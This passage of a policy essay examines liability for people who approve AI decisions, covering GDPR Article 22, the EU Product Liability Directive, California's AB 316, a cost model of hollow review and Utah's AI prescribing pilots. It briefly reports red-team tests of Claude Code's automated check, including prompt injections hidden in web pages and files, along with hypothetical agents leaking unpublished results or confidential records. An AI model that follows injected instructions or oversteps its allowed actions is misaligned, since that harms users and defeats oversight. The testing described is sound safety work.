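Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the lawfulness of a decision can depend on how much a human was involved in it. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such decisions are generally unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision, but European data protection authorities do not accept token involvement. Their guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

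In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that treating the score as mere preparation would have let the companies get around Article 22. The article would then have covered neither the bank, which had no automated process of its own,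 nor SCHUFA, which made no formal decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate a score, and treats the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The court in effect relied on an agreement rate. Such a rate is poor evidence of whether a reviewer catches errors, but it is more relevant here because Article 22 concerns who makes the decision, not whether the decision is correct. A lender that always follows an excellent score may make few mistakes and still leave the decision to the score. Judge Drozd drew a similar distinction in the Cigna case.

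The ruling does not settle how much independent thought a person must give a decision for it to fall outside Article 22. A doctor who examines the patient with diabetes, reads her results and then agrees with the software has probably made a decision, while one who clicks through a list of doses may not have. If Article 22 applies, the patient can claim damages under the GDPR from the organisations that processed her data, but she must prove that the breach caused her injury.

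The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22 in a separate package of changes to digital law. A draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an account of the negotiations by the digital rights group EDRi.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does much more to prevent a developer from using the approver to avoid liability. It defines software as a product, with or without hardware, which makes software subject to strict liability. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026.

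Suppose the insulin case happens in an EU country in 2028, with software released in 2027, and the patient sues the developer. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

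Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's act or omission, such as the doctor's approval, also contributed to the damage. If the software was defective and injured the patient, the developer owes her the full €1 million, even if the doctor should have caught the mistake. A disclaimer or cap in the hospital's contract cannot reduce what she receives either.

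Under the directive, national law still governs claims between the developer and the hospital, so an indemnity could shift the whole €1 million cost back to the hospital. A hospital can also legally become the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the developer's control and then puts the modified version into use.

The doctor's role could also affect whether the software counts as defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of its instructions and presentation. The developer could argue that nobody should expect perfection from a tool that tells doctors to check every dose. The patient could reply that the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that decades of research make over-reliance foreseeable. How courts resolve this will matter more than Article 13 when the software made an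 occasional error within its advertised accuracy.

People who approve a system's actions have weaker protection when they are the ones injured. The directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault, so a driver who ignored the road could lose part of a claim that a pedestrian would win in full. The directive also doesn't cover many of the losses that approved actions cause. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but excludes data used professionally and property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company whose coding agent wipes its customer database can't rely on it, and neither can a patient whose only loss is an unpaid insurance claim.

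The EU's AI Liability Directive, an earlier proposal that has since been withdrawn, gave the human decision more weight. It would have made it easier to sue for negligence when AI caused harm, but its drafters saw no need to cover cases in which a person considered the AI's advice and then acted on it. Berz criticises the assumption that such cases are no harder than ordinary negligence claims, because a clinician may have no way to question the advice.

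### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Few defendants seem to have tried this defence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of it succeeding, and its main example of an attempt involved Air Canada. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. No employee had approved the chatbot's message, so the only person the airline could blame was Moffatt, whom it faulted for not following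 a link to the correct policy.

Business groups feared that the bill would also keep out legitimate evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault. That was fair, since a developer should be able to show that a hospital ignored clear instructions, but it also means that the statute does little for an approver.

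Suppose a California jury in the insulin case awards $400,000 for pain and suffering and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the doctor and 30 per cent to the developer. Defendants in California generally pay only their own share of such damages, so the developer would owe $120,000 and the doctor's side $280,000. For medical bills and lost earnings, the patient could collect the full amount from either. AB 316 stops the developer from telling the jury that the software acted alone, but the developer can still argue that the doctor should have refused the dose.

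## Whether sign-off rules reward hollow review over bounded designs

If a developer can argue in court that the doctor should have refused the dose, it has a financial reason to require a doctor's approval. The developer of the insulin software could instead have built a bounded design, which limits a system's possible actions in advance so that safety does not depend on someone catching each error. The software could recommend no dose until it had the patient's kidney results, and never recommend more than a fixed maximum. The developer's choice depends partly on who would pay for accidents.

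### A firm's choice in figures

A simple formula gives the expected cost to the firm:

private cost = K + (1 − s)qH

K is the cost of the design, including staff time and any useful functions the firm gives up. The chance of serious harm is q, the size of the loss is H, and s is the share of the loss that a human signature shifts to others, such as the approver, the approver's employer, an insurer, or an injured person who is never compensated. The total cost to society is K + qH, because shifting a loss does not make it smaller. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature that only raises s achieves nothing by their measure.

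The figures below are invented, with H set at $1,000,000. Under hollow review, a doctor signs each dose with no time to check it. Under real review, the doctor has time, training and the patient's records. The bounded design has no signature for the firm to point to, so s is zero.

| Design | K | q | s | Private cost | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow review | $20,000 | 10% | 0.8 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
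| Real review | $80,000 | 3% | 0.8 | $86,000 | $110,000 |
| Bounded design | $50,000 | 2% | 0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Hollow review has an expected loss of $100,000, but the firm bears only $20,000 of it. A firm that minimises its own costs therefore picks the design with the highest total cost. It saves $30,000 compared with the bounded design and leaves other people with an expected loss of $80,000.

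Hollow review becomes cheaper for the firm than the bounded design once s falls below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, hollow review costs $20,000 plus half of $100,000, which equals the bounded design's $70,000.

Persuading the firm to replace hollow review with real review is harder. Real review costs $60,000 more and reduces the expected loss by $70,000, so it pays only if the firm bears more than six-sevenths of the loss (s below about 0.14). The exact threshold means little, since the inputs are invented. But careful review costs money on every request, including the harmless ones, so it is worth buying only if the firm bears a lot of the loss.

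Real review is sometimes better than the bounded design. If the design's limits blocked so many useful recommendations that K rose to $120,000, its total cost would be $140,000, and a firm that bore every loss itself would choose real review at $110,000. With the other figures unchanged, real review is better for society whenever the bounded design's K exceeds $90,000.

### What a bounded design gives up

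In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a research group head who lets an AI agent handle dozens of her emails an hour. If she approves each one, she saves hardly any time, but if she only looks at general patterns afterwards, she may find out too late that the agent has sent unpublished results to a journalist.

They propose that she decide in advance what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask her, then inspect its records and revise the rules. They present this as a complement to reviewing individual actions. The table's three rows therefore separate the options too sharply, because a sensible bounded design would usually keep a few approvals. The limits could also improve those approvals. If they safely handle nine-tenths of the cases, a reviewer who had 72 seconds for each case would have 12 minutes for each of the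 rest.

Limits can fail too. The research leader might forget to write a rule about journalists, the agent might misinterpret or break the rule, or she might miss the breach when she reads the records. Baum and colleagues argue that she would be morally answerable even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That standard is reasonable for a company designing a product, but much harsher on a customer filling in the developer's settings page. The customer could become a moral crumple zone without approving any particular action.

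### How much of the loss a firm can shift

Nobody has a reliable estimate of s, but two earlier examples show how widely it can vary. The *Benavides* jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the responsibility, so s was 0.67 for compensation, high enough to make hollow review profitable in the invented example. Punitive damages then raised Tesla's bill to nearly twice the whole loss, though that award is under appeal.

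In the English insulin case, if a judge held the developer 60 per cent responsible, s would be 0.4, too low for hollow review to be profitable. A contract capping the developer's liability at £50,000 would raise s to 0.95.

The cap also shows a weakness in the model, because it would protect the developer whether or not a doctor signed anything. If a contract let the firm shift 80 per cent of the loss under every design, the bounded design would cost the firm $54,000, still more than the $40,000 for hollow review. Ordinary limits on liability can therefore make hollow review cheaper for the firm without any special rule about signatures, so a reform that dealt only with signatures might change less than its supporters expect.

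A hospital that understood it was taking on an expected loss of $80,000 could demand a lower price or an indemnity. A discount of more than $30,000 would be enough to make hollow review cost the firm more than the bounded design.

Developers sometimes accept the risk. According to *Humans in the Loop*, the developer of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor confirming the result, carries medical malpractice insurance. Because no clinician makes the diagnosis, no obvious person is liable for it, and a clinic might hesitate to buy the system unless someone else accepted the liability.

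Bargaining works less well when customers don't know how weak the review is. To judge that, they would need the catch rate, which firms rarely measure. A firm may prefer not to measure it, since a poor result would help an injured person's lawyers, although Anthropic published its own catch rate. A medical summariser is also unlikely to negotiate higher pay for the risk of being blamed.

The injured person usually has no part in the negotiation. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits, along with other problems in negligence and product liability law, make injured people less likely to recover their losses. Any uncompensated loss is part of s, and nobody has demanded a discount for it.

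### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

The best defence of blaming approvers is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for mistakes. In the model, this would lower q, the chance of harm under hollow review. If accountability cut q from 10 to 5 per cent, the total cost of hollow review would fall to $70,000, the same as for the bounded design. To achieve that, reviewers who caught 13.6 per cent of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would have to catch about 57 per cent.

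Some experiments support the idea that accountability reduces errors when people work with automation. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students in a flight simulator made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but accountability eliminated that difference. The result is encouraging, but each of the four conditions had only about 13 students.

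Results with professionals are weaker. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had participants choose job applicants with help from an AI dashboard, a task closer to ordinary office work. The researchers told some participants that the system could make errors, told others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest only general information. Those warned about errors checked more thoroughly than those given general information, but those told they were responsible did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

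The difference may lie in what accountability meant to the participants. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability among people using automation, by Skitka's team and by Shah and Bliss, and noted that an authority figure was present in such research. Expecting to explain yourself to someone in the room is a much stronger pressure than reading that you are responsible, much like reading a notice beside an "approve" button.

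Wilkins tried to create accountability without the authority figure. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner, half expecting an interview afterwards and half believing that nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources and earned different scores, but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game did not test whether participants would catch a machine's errors. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long accountability's effects last, which matters for someone who approves requests every day for years.

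People also have to be accountable for the right thing. Skitka's students were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, whereas Cigna scored Debby Day on how quickly she handled cases. An approver who answers to a manager for speed every month, and to a court for accuracy perhaps once in a career, has good reason to be fast. Accountability can probably improve review, but only for people who also have the time and information to act on it, and supplying those makes real review expensive.

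### The case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise does harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use.

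The argument is persuasive about *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, there is no reason to use the scores if they cannot alter sentences, and if they can, the court should have examined whether they were accurate and fair enough for that purpose.

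Green also argues that oversight moves responsibility from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support to offer job seekers. When critics objected, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. The service could take credit for the algorithm's successes and leave staff to answer for its mistakes.

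Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, and the chief said facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But Green reports that the chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, which means an officer using it properly would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

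The officers investigated badly, and better work would have prevented the arrest. But the chief and the vendors had given busy officers a tool that was nearly always wrong. The city bore some responsibility too. In 2024 it settled the man's lawsuit for $300,000 and barred officers from arresting anyone on a facial recognition match alone, which is a sort of bounded rule.

Human review can also make decisions worse. Green cites studies in which American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In a London trial of live facial recognition, officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

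But Green's conclusion is too sweeping. An evaluation that Green cites found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. *Humans in the Loop* describes a more striking example from Michigan, which used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44 per cent is still terrible. Even so, removing the reviewers would have been a poor response. It would have been better to let the software flag suspicious claims but not take anyone's money.

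In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify a different problem: the European Union's oversight rules divide responsibility wrongly between developers and deployers. The Act expressly requires developers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires effective oversight, so a warning in the developer's manual is not enough, and deployers must also address the causes they control.

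This would be difficult to enforce, because one bad decision rarely proves that the overseer was biased, though experts could look for signs such as very short review times. People also sometimes disagree about which decision was right. Suppose a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which fails the developer's own test for unfair disadvantage, because the test requires each group's rate to be at least 80 per cent of the best group's. An overseer could still reasonably conclude that the selection was fair, and a court could not easily call that judgement automation bias.

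This helps explain why hollow and real review have the same s in the table. If a court can't tell them apart, the firm gets the same protection from either and buys the cheaper one. If courts could recognise hollow review and let it shift only 30 per cent of the loss, it would cost the firm $90,000 and become the worst choice. Judge Drozd's ruling in the Cigna case and the EU court's in SCHUFA suggest that judges can do this when they have information about thousands of decisions, but a patient injured by one wrong dose may have information about only that decision.

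*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related criticism of British and European law. It argues that oversight arrangements differ greatly in what they can achieve, and that many failures are outside the human's control. Courts that ignore those differences risk scapegoating someone who had little chance of preventing the harm.

### Rules that make a human reviewer cheaper than a safer system

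Having a human reviewer can save a firm money before anything goes wrong. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports a health professional's decisions does not count as a medical device if the professional can independently examine the basis for its recommendations. Its developer then avoids the expense and delay of review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* links this exemption to a general legal assumption that technology is safer when a human monitors it.

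*Humans in the Loop* points out a gap in the rule, which requires the developer to intend that the professional review the recommendation but does not require that the review happen. To stay within the exemption, a team at Duke University's hospital system worked with regulators to ensure that Sepsis Watch, which warns staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection, counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

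In the model, such rules change K rather than s. When s is 0.4, hollow review costs the firm $80,000, so it prefers the bounded design at $70,000. If regulatory approval to operate without a clinician cost another $15,000, the bounded design would cost $85,000 and the firm would return to hollow review. Making firms bear more of the losses might therefore fail if another rule still rewarded them for including a human. The approval process may also make the product safer, so the $15,000 would not necessarily be wasted.

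The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption, as Laux and Ruschemeier describe it in their early 2025 analysis. A system in a normally high-risk field can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Developers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the Act does not define proper review. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so many hiring and credit-scoring tools do not qualify.

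Government agencies could also add a human reviewer mainly to protect their decisions from appeal. Teachers in Houston successfully challenged an evaluation algorithm because its secrecy prevented them from contesting their scores. *Humans in the Loop* argues that such challenges are harder to win when a human makes the decision.

### What people contribute besides catching errors

Crootof, Kaminski and Price object to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", not to human involvement itself. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they see that an algorithm lacks some human ability and add a human to supply it, without asking whether the two will work well together. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine roles a person might play, few of which would appear in a calculation of q.

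People can correct errors or take over when a system breaks down. They can also explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect, accept responsibility, slow a process that moves too fast, or help others use the system. Some are there to preserve jobs, or merely to show that somebody has done something about the risk.

Several of these are good reasons to require a person even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. Someone refused parole may want to tell their story to a human and hear the reasons for the decision. A 2021 study found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but the source of the data mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI decided. People may therefore object less to the machine than to a judgement based on information gathered for another purpose.

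The slowness of human approval can also be useful. Regulators could restrain high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade, even if that person never spotted an error. Cigna's patients once benefited similarly, because the cost of a doctor's review made small claims not worth denying.

Some decisions are also hard to bound. A legislature can set a maximum prison sentence, but someone still has to choose a sentence within that limit, and the difference between one year and five is enormous for the defendant.

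These arguments support real review much better than hollow review. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds doesn't listen to patients, explain anything or slow the process. Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that holding people responsible can be legitimate if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. A legislature that values human judgement for its own sake should be willing to make firms pay for that time, even where a bounded design would be cheaper.

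### Evidence of firms' motives

A firm can follow the incentive in the model without meaning to make anyone a scapegoat. If accidents mostly cost other people money, the savings from hollow review will appear in the firm's accounts and the losses won't. Its managers may believe that the reviewers are catching errors.

There is little direct evidence that firms keep approvers to shift blame. *Humans in the Loop* argues that as long as the law holds the nearest human liable, designers will want a human there, even one who can't affect the decision. The paper infers this from incentives. Its reasoning about liability is sound, and the malpractice insurance for IDx-DR fits it, but neither shows why a particular company kept a particular reviewer.

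The Duke example is direct evidence that a legal category influenced how a team positioned its product, but the team wanted to avoid device regulation and worked openly with officials. The former Cigna officials' accounts come closer, though they suggest the company wanted to save money, not to blame the doctors. Disclaimers that make users responsible for checking an AI's output show that a developer wants to limit its liability, but not that it would have removed the human if it couldn't limit that liability.

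It is unclear why Tesla's Autopilot sometimes returns control to the driver just before impact. *Humans in the Loop* suggests that this lets the company say Autopilot was not on during the crash. But a system may also give up control because it has detected a situation it can't handle, and Tesla's published safety statistics count crashes in which Autopilot switched off within five seconds of impact. The timing fits both explanations, so settling the question would take other evidence, such as an engineer's message proposing the handoff as a legal defence.

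The same difficulty arises outside business. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. Its captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards against transferring the steering by accident. Two helmsmen then failed to notice which station was steering, because the screen showed it in very small type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, but he eventually pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. It also committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. Officials might have acted this way to protect the system, or because they believed the captain was at fault. After surveying the crews who used the touchscreen controls, the Navy later decided to replace them with physical throttles and wheels.

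## Ways to match responsibility to control

A useful reform either gives approvers more control or moves responsibility to someone who already has that control. It also has to work when firms would rather comply only on paper. A reform can work without anyone establishing why a firm keeps its approvers, just as the Navy could replace its touchscreens without deciding whether it had treated the captain of the *McCain* fairly.

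### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners with threat image projection software, which superimposes a picture of a gun, knife or bomb on the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. Screeners who press the alarm button are told that the threat was fictional, and those who miss it are also notified. The results give the airport a catch rate for each screener. A hospital or software firm could test its approvers the same way by planting errors at an approval gate, provided those errors can never take effect. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text that its testers saw.

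Regularly planting harmful requests may also keep reviewers alert. In a laboratory version of bag screening in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. The researchers reported in 2007 that short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, planting one in every 100 makes harmful requests about 11 times as common and takes roughly 1 per cent of the reviewer's time. The measured catch rate may then be higher than it would be without planted requests, but that hardly matters if the firm keeps planting them.

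To estimate one reviewer's catch rate of around 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points, a firm needs about 96 planted errors, which takes 19 working weeks at one a day. A team of 50 reviewers would get through that many in two days at the same rate. Anthropic planted only one command per tester, yet its estimate for the whole group is accurate to about two points. The group figure is also fairer, because a low score across a whole team suggests a fault in the job, while individual scores give managers a new reason to discipline people for that fault.

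A firm could inflate its catch rate by planting obvious errors or fakes that reviewers learn to recognise. In leaked results from 2015, undercover government testers got mock weapons or explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The airports were already testing screeners with projected images of threats in bags, though some of the undercover tests involved items hidden on a person's body, which those images could not have covered. An outside organisation should therefore choose the errors, ideally from real incidents, and firms should publish both the catch rate and how many harmless requests their reviewers refuse.

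Publishing how often reviewers accept planted errors could help approvers but carries a legal risk for the firm. If 86 per cent of a firm's reviewers accept the same planted error, the firm will struggle to argue that any competent person would have refused it. Firms are unlikely to volunteer such evidence, so publication probably has to be compulsory.

### Approving plans and finished work

A reviewer who spends five seconds on each of 100 prompts could instead spend 100 seconds on each of five plans in the same total time. Plans also let the reviewer see actions together, and Baum and colleagues point out that some failures emerge only across many of an agent's actions. An agent might send 20 emails that each reveal a harmless detail of an unpublished study, and a person approving them one at a time could easily miss that together they give away the result.

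Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but Anthropic's tester study planted dangerous commands only in single prompts. Repeating the study with a dangerous step in a plan would show whether the extra attention helps users catch it.

Some companies have moved human review to the end of the agent's work. According to Anthropic, Adobe's merchandising team lets Claude build and check web pages, then gives engineers the finished code changes to review. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight and has people review their work in the morning. Reviewers can then run the code and examine the whole change before accepting it. But rejecting the work at that point doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

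Approving a plan also makes the approver answerable for more. A firm could have its agent present a vague plan, such as "tidy the repository", or a long one with a dangerous step near the end, and later claim that the user consented to everything that followed. Approval should therefore cover only actions that the plan named in terms the user could understand, and the agent should need fresh approval to depart from the plan. This brings back some of the interruptions that plans were supposed to remove.

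### Automated checks and fixed prohibitions

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. An automated check evaluates each action, but some actions are prohibited regardless of the result. For example, Claude is not allowed to send code or secrets outside the user's environment in auto mode. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can also add their own prohibitions.

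Outside tests give mixed evidence on how well the check works. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, and the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were designed to find the check's weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in web pages and files, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The check can explain very little of that result, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09 per cent of such attacks without any check.

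Automated checks also interrupt work. At Gusto, a payroll company, about one session in ten includes a blocked action. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure does not show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

Suppose an agent in auto mode publishes a client's confidential records and the check misses it. No employee clicked "approve", so the client would naturally pursue the company that used the agent. In California, AB 316 stops that company from arguing that the AI acted on its own. The company could try to recover its losses from the developer, but their contract may limit the developer's liability. The employee who typed the original instruction is in a better position than before, though a manager could still fault them for leaving the agent unattended.

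Responsibility depends on who chose the settings. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so the company is responsible for that choice. A person who deliberately leaves auto mode to run a forbidden command is more clearly responsible, because they took an unusual step for a specific purpose. The developer is responsible for how well the check works and for making it the default. A developer could blur its responsibility by defining forbidden actions narrowly and prompting the user to decide every difficult case.

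Some medical software also works without routine approval. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes a tool from Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' lists, while people audit a sample. Hardian, a consultancy, argues that manufacturers have come to rely on clinicians' review to pass risk to users. Hardian has an interest in autonomous tools because Oxipit is one of its clients, but it concedes that they need stronger evidence. That higher standard is right, because if the software classes a scan showing a tumour as normal, a radiologist may never look at it.

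### Utah's acne prescriber

A pilot in Utah combines limits on the software with human review that shrinks in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions under physician oversight. Patients answer a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles, and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

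Much of the system's safety comes from limits on what it can do. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it treats only adults, prescribes only creams and other topical treatments, does not cover severe acne, and chooses only from approved treatment pathways. A mistake is therefore unlikely to do as much damage as a fivefold overdose of insulin could. However, restricting the treatments does not stop the software from mistaking another skin disease for acne, and the patient could lose weeks before seeing a doctor.

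ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third.

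The frequency affects liability. Suppose the software overlooks an allergy that a patient entered in the questionnaire, and the cream causes a severe reaction two days later. Under ordinary negligence law, liability at each stage would likely be as follows.

| Stage | Who could have prevented the reaction | Likely targets of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Nolla and both physicians | The physicians, their employer if they have one, and Nolla |
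| Review of every case afterwards | Nolla, and a physician only if the review came within two days | Nolla, and the physician only for harm that a timely review should have stopped |
| Review of a sample | Nolla, in most cases | Nolla, and a physician only if the case was in the sample and the review was careless |

With weekly reviews, most second-stage physicians would have the skill and information to spot the error but would not see the prescription until after the patient had reacted. At any stage, physicians who designed or ran the supervision could also face claims that they did it badly.

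The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and forbids it to disclaim liability to users for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla also had to show the state its terms of service before the launch. The ban on disclaimers covers terms for users, so it would not by itself prevent Nolla from asking its physicians to indemnify the company.

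An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, deals more directly with people whose names appear on an AI's decisions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing authority will not discipline a provider who is only the "named prescriber" on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. This protects the licence of someone with almost no control over the renewal, but patients keep their legal remedies, so the provider could still be sued.

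It is less certain whether the patient would win against the company. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. The health law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI itself, according to Fortune (2026), which at least gives an injured patient a source of compensation. The American College of Physicians wants clear lines of responsibility before any reduction in physicians' review.

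Federal law is another gap. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA approval.

### Whether the pilot's tests can detect a problem

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and at least 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians. A physician who approves everything without looking produces 100 per cent agreement, so careless reviews let the company drop physician review sooner. Having two physicians judge independently helps, but both could still follow the AI.

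A better test would have physicians write down their own choice before seeing the AI's and count only those first answers. In the heart-sound trial, participants' first answers were more accurate than their final ones. This would take more of the physicians' time, but only for the early patients. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in earlier real cases, so it could meet the 95 per cent threshold without improving.

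Doctronic's early results suggest that agreement targets can still be informative when physicians disagree with the AI. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Doctronic had previously reported that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 per cent of 500 telehealth consultations. The tasks differ and the pilot's sample was small, but a patient would want to know why physicians disagreed with about one in eleven recommended renewals before the company stopped consulting them.

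The absence of serious harm in a small group is weak evidence of safety. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. With 500 patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. In the last stage, each wrong prescription that causes no visible side effect has a one-in-ten chance of review. If the AI makes five such errors in a month, a physician has about a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Sampling can reveal that a system has become much worse, but it protects individual patients very little.

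For mild acne, that is probably acceptable. But a company might cite a year of treating acne without problems as a reason to prescribe something riskier under the same light review. Utah can prevent this because Nolla may offer only what its approved proposal specifies, and any amendment needs the state's written agreement.

### Immunity for the user of a self-driving car

British law will go further and remove criminal responsibility for how the car drives from the person in the driver's seat. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in a position to control an authorised self-driving vehicle but not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light or hits a pedestrian, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way it drove. Responsibility for the driving passes to an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer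 or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

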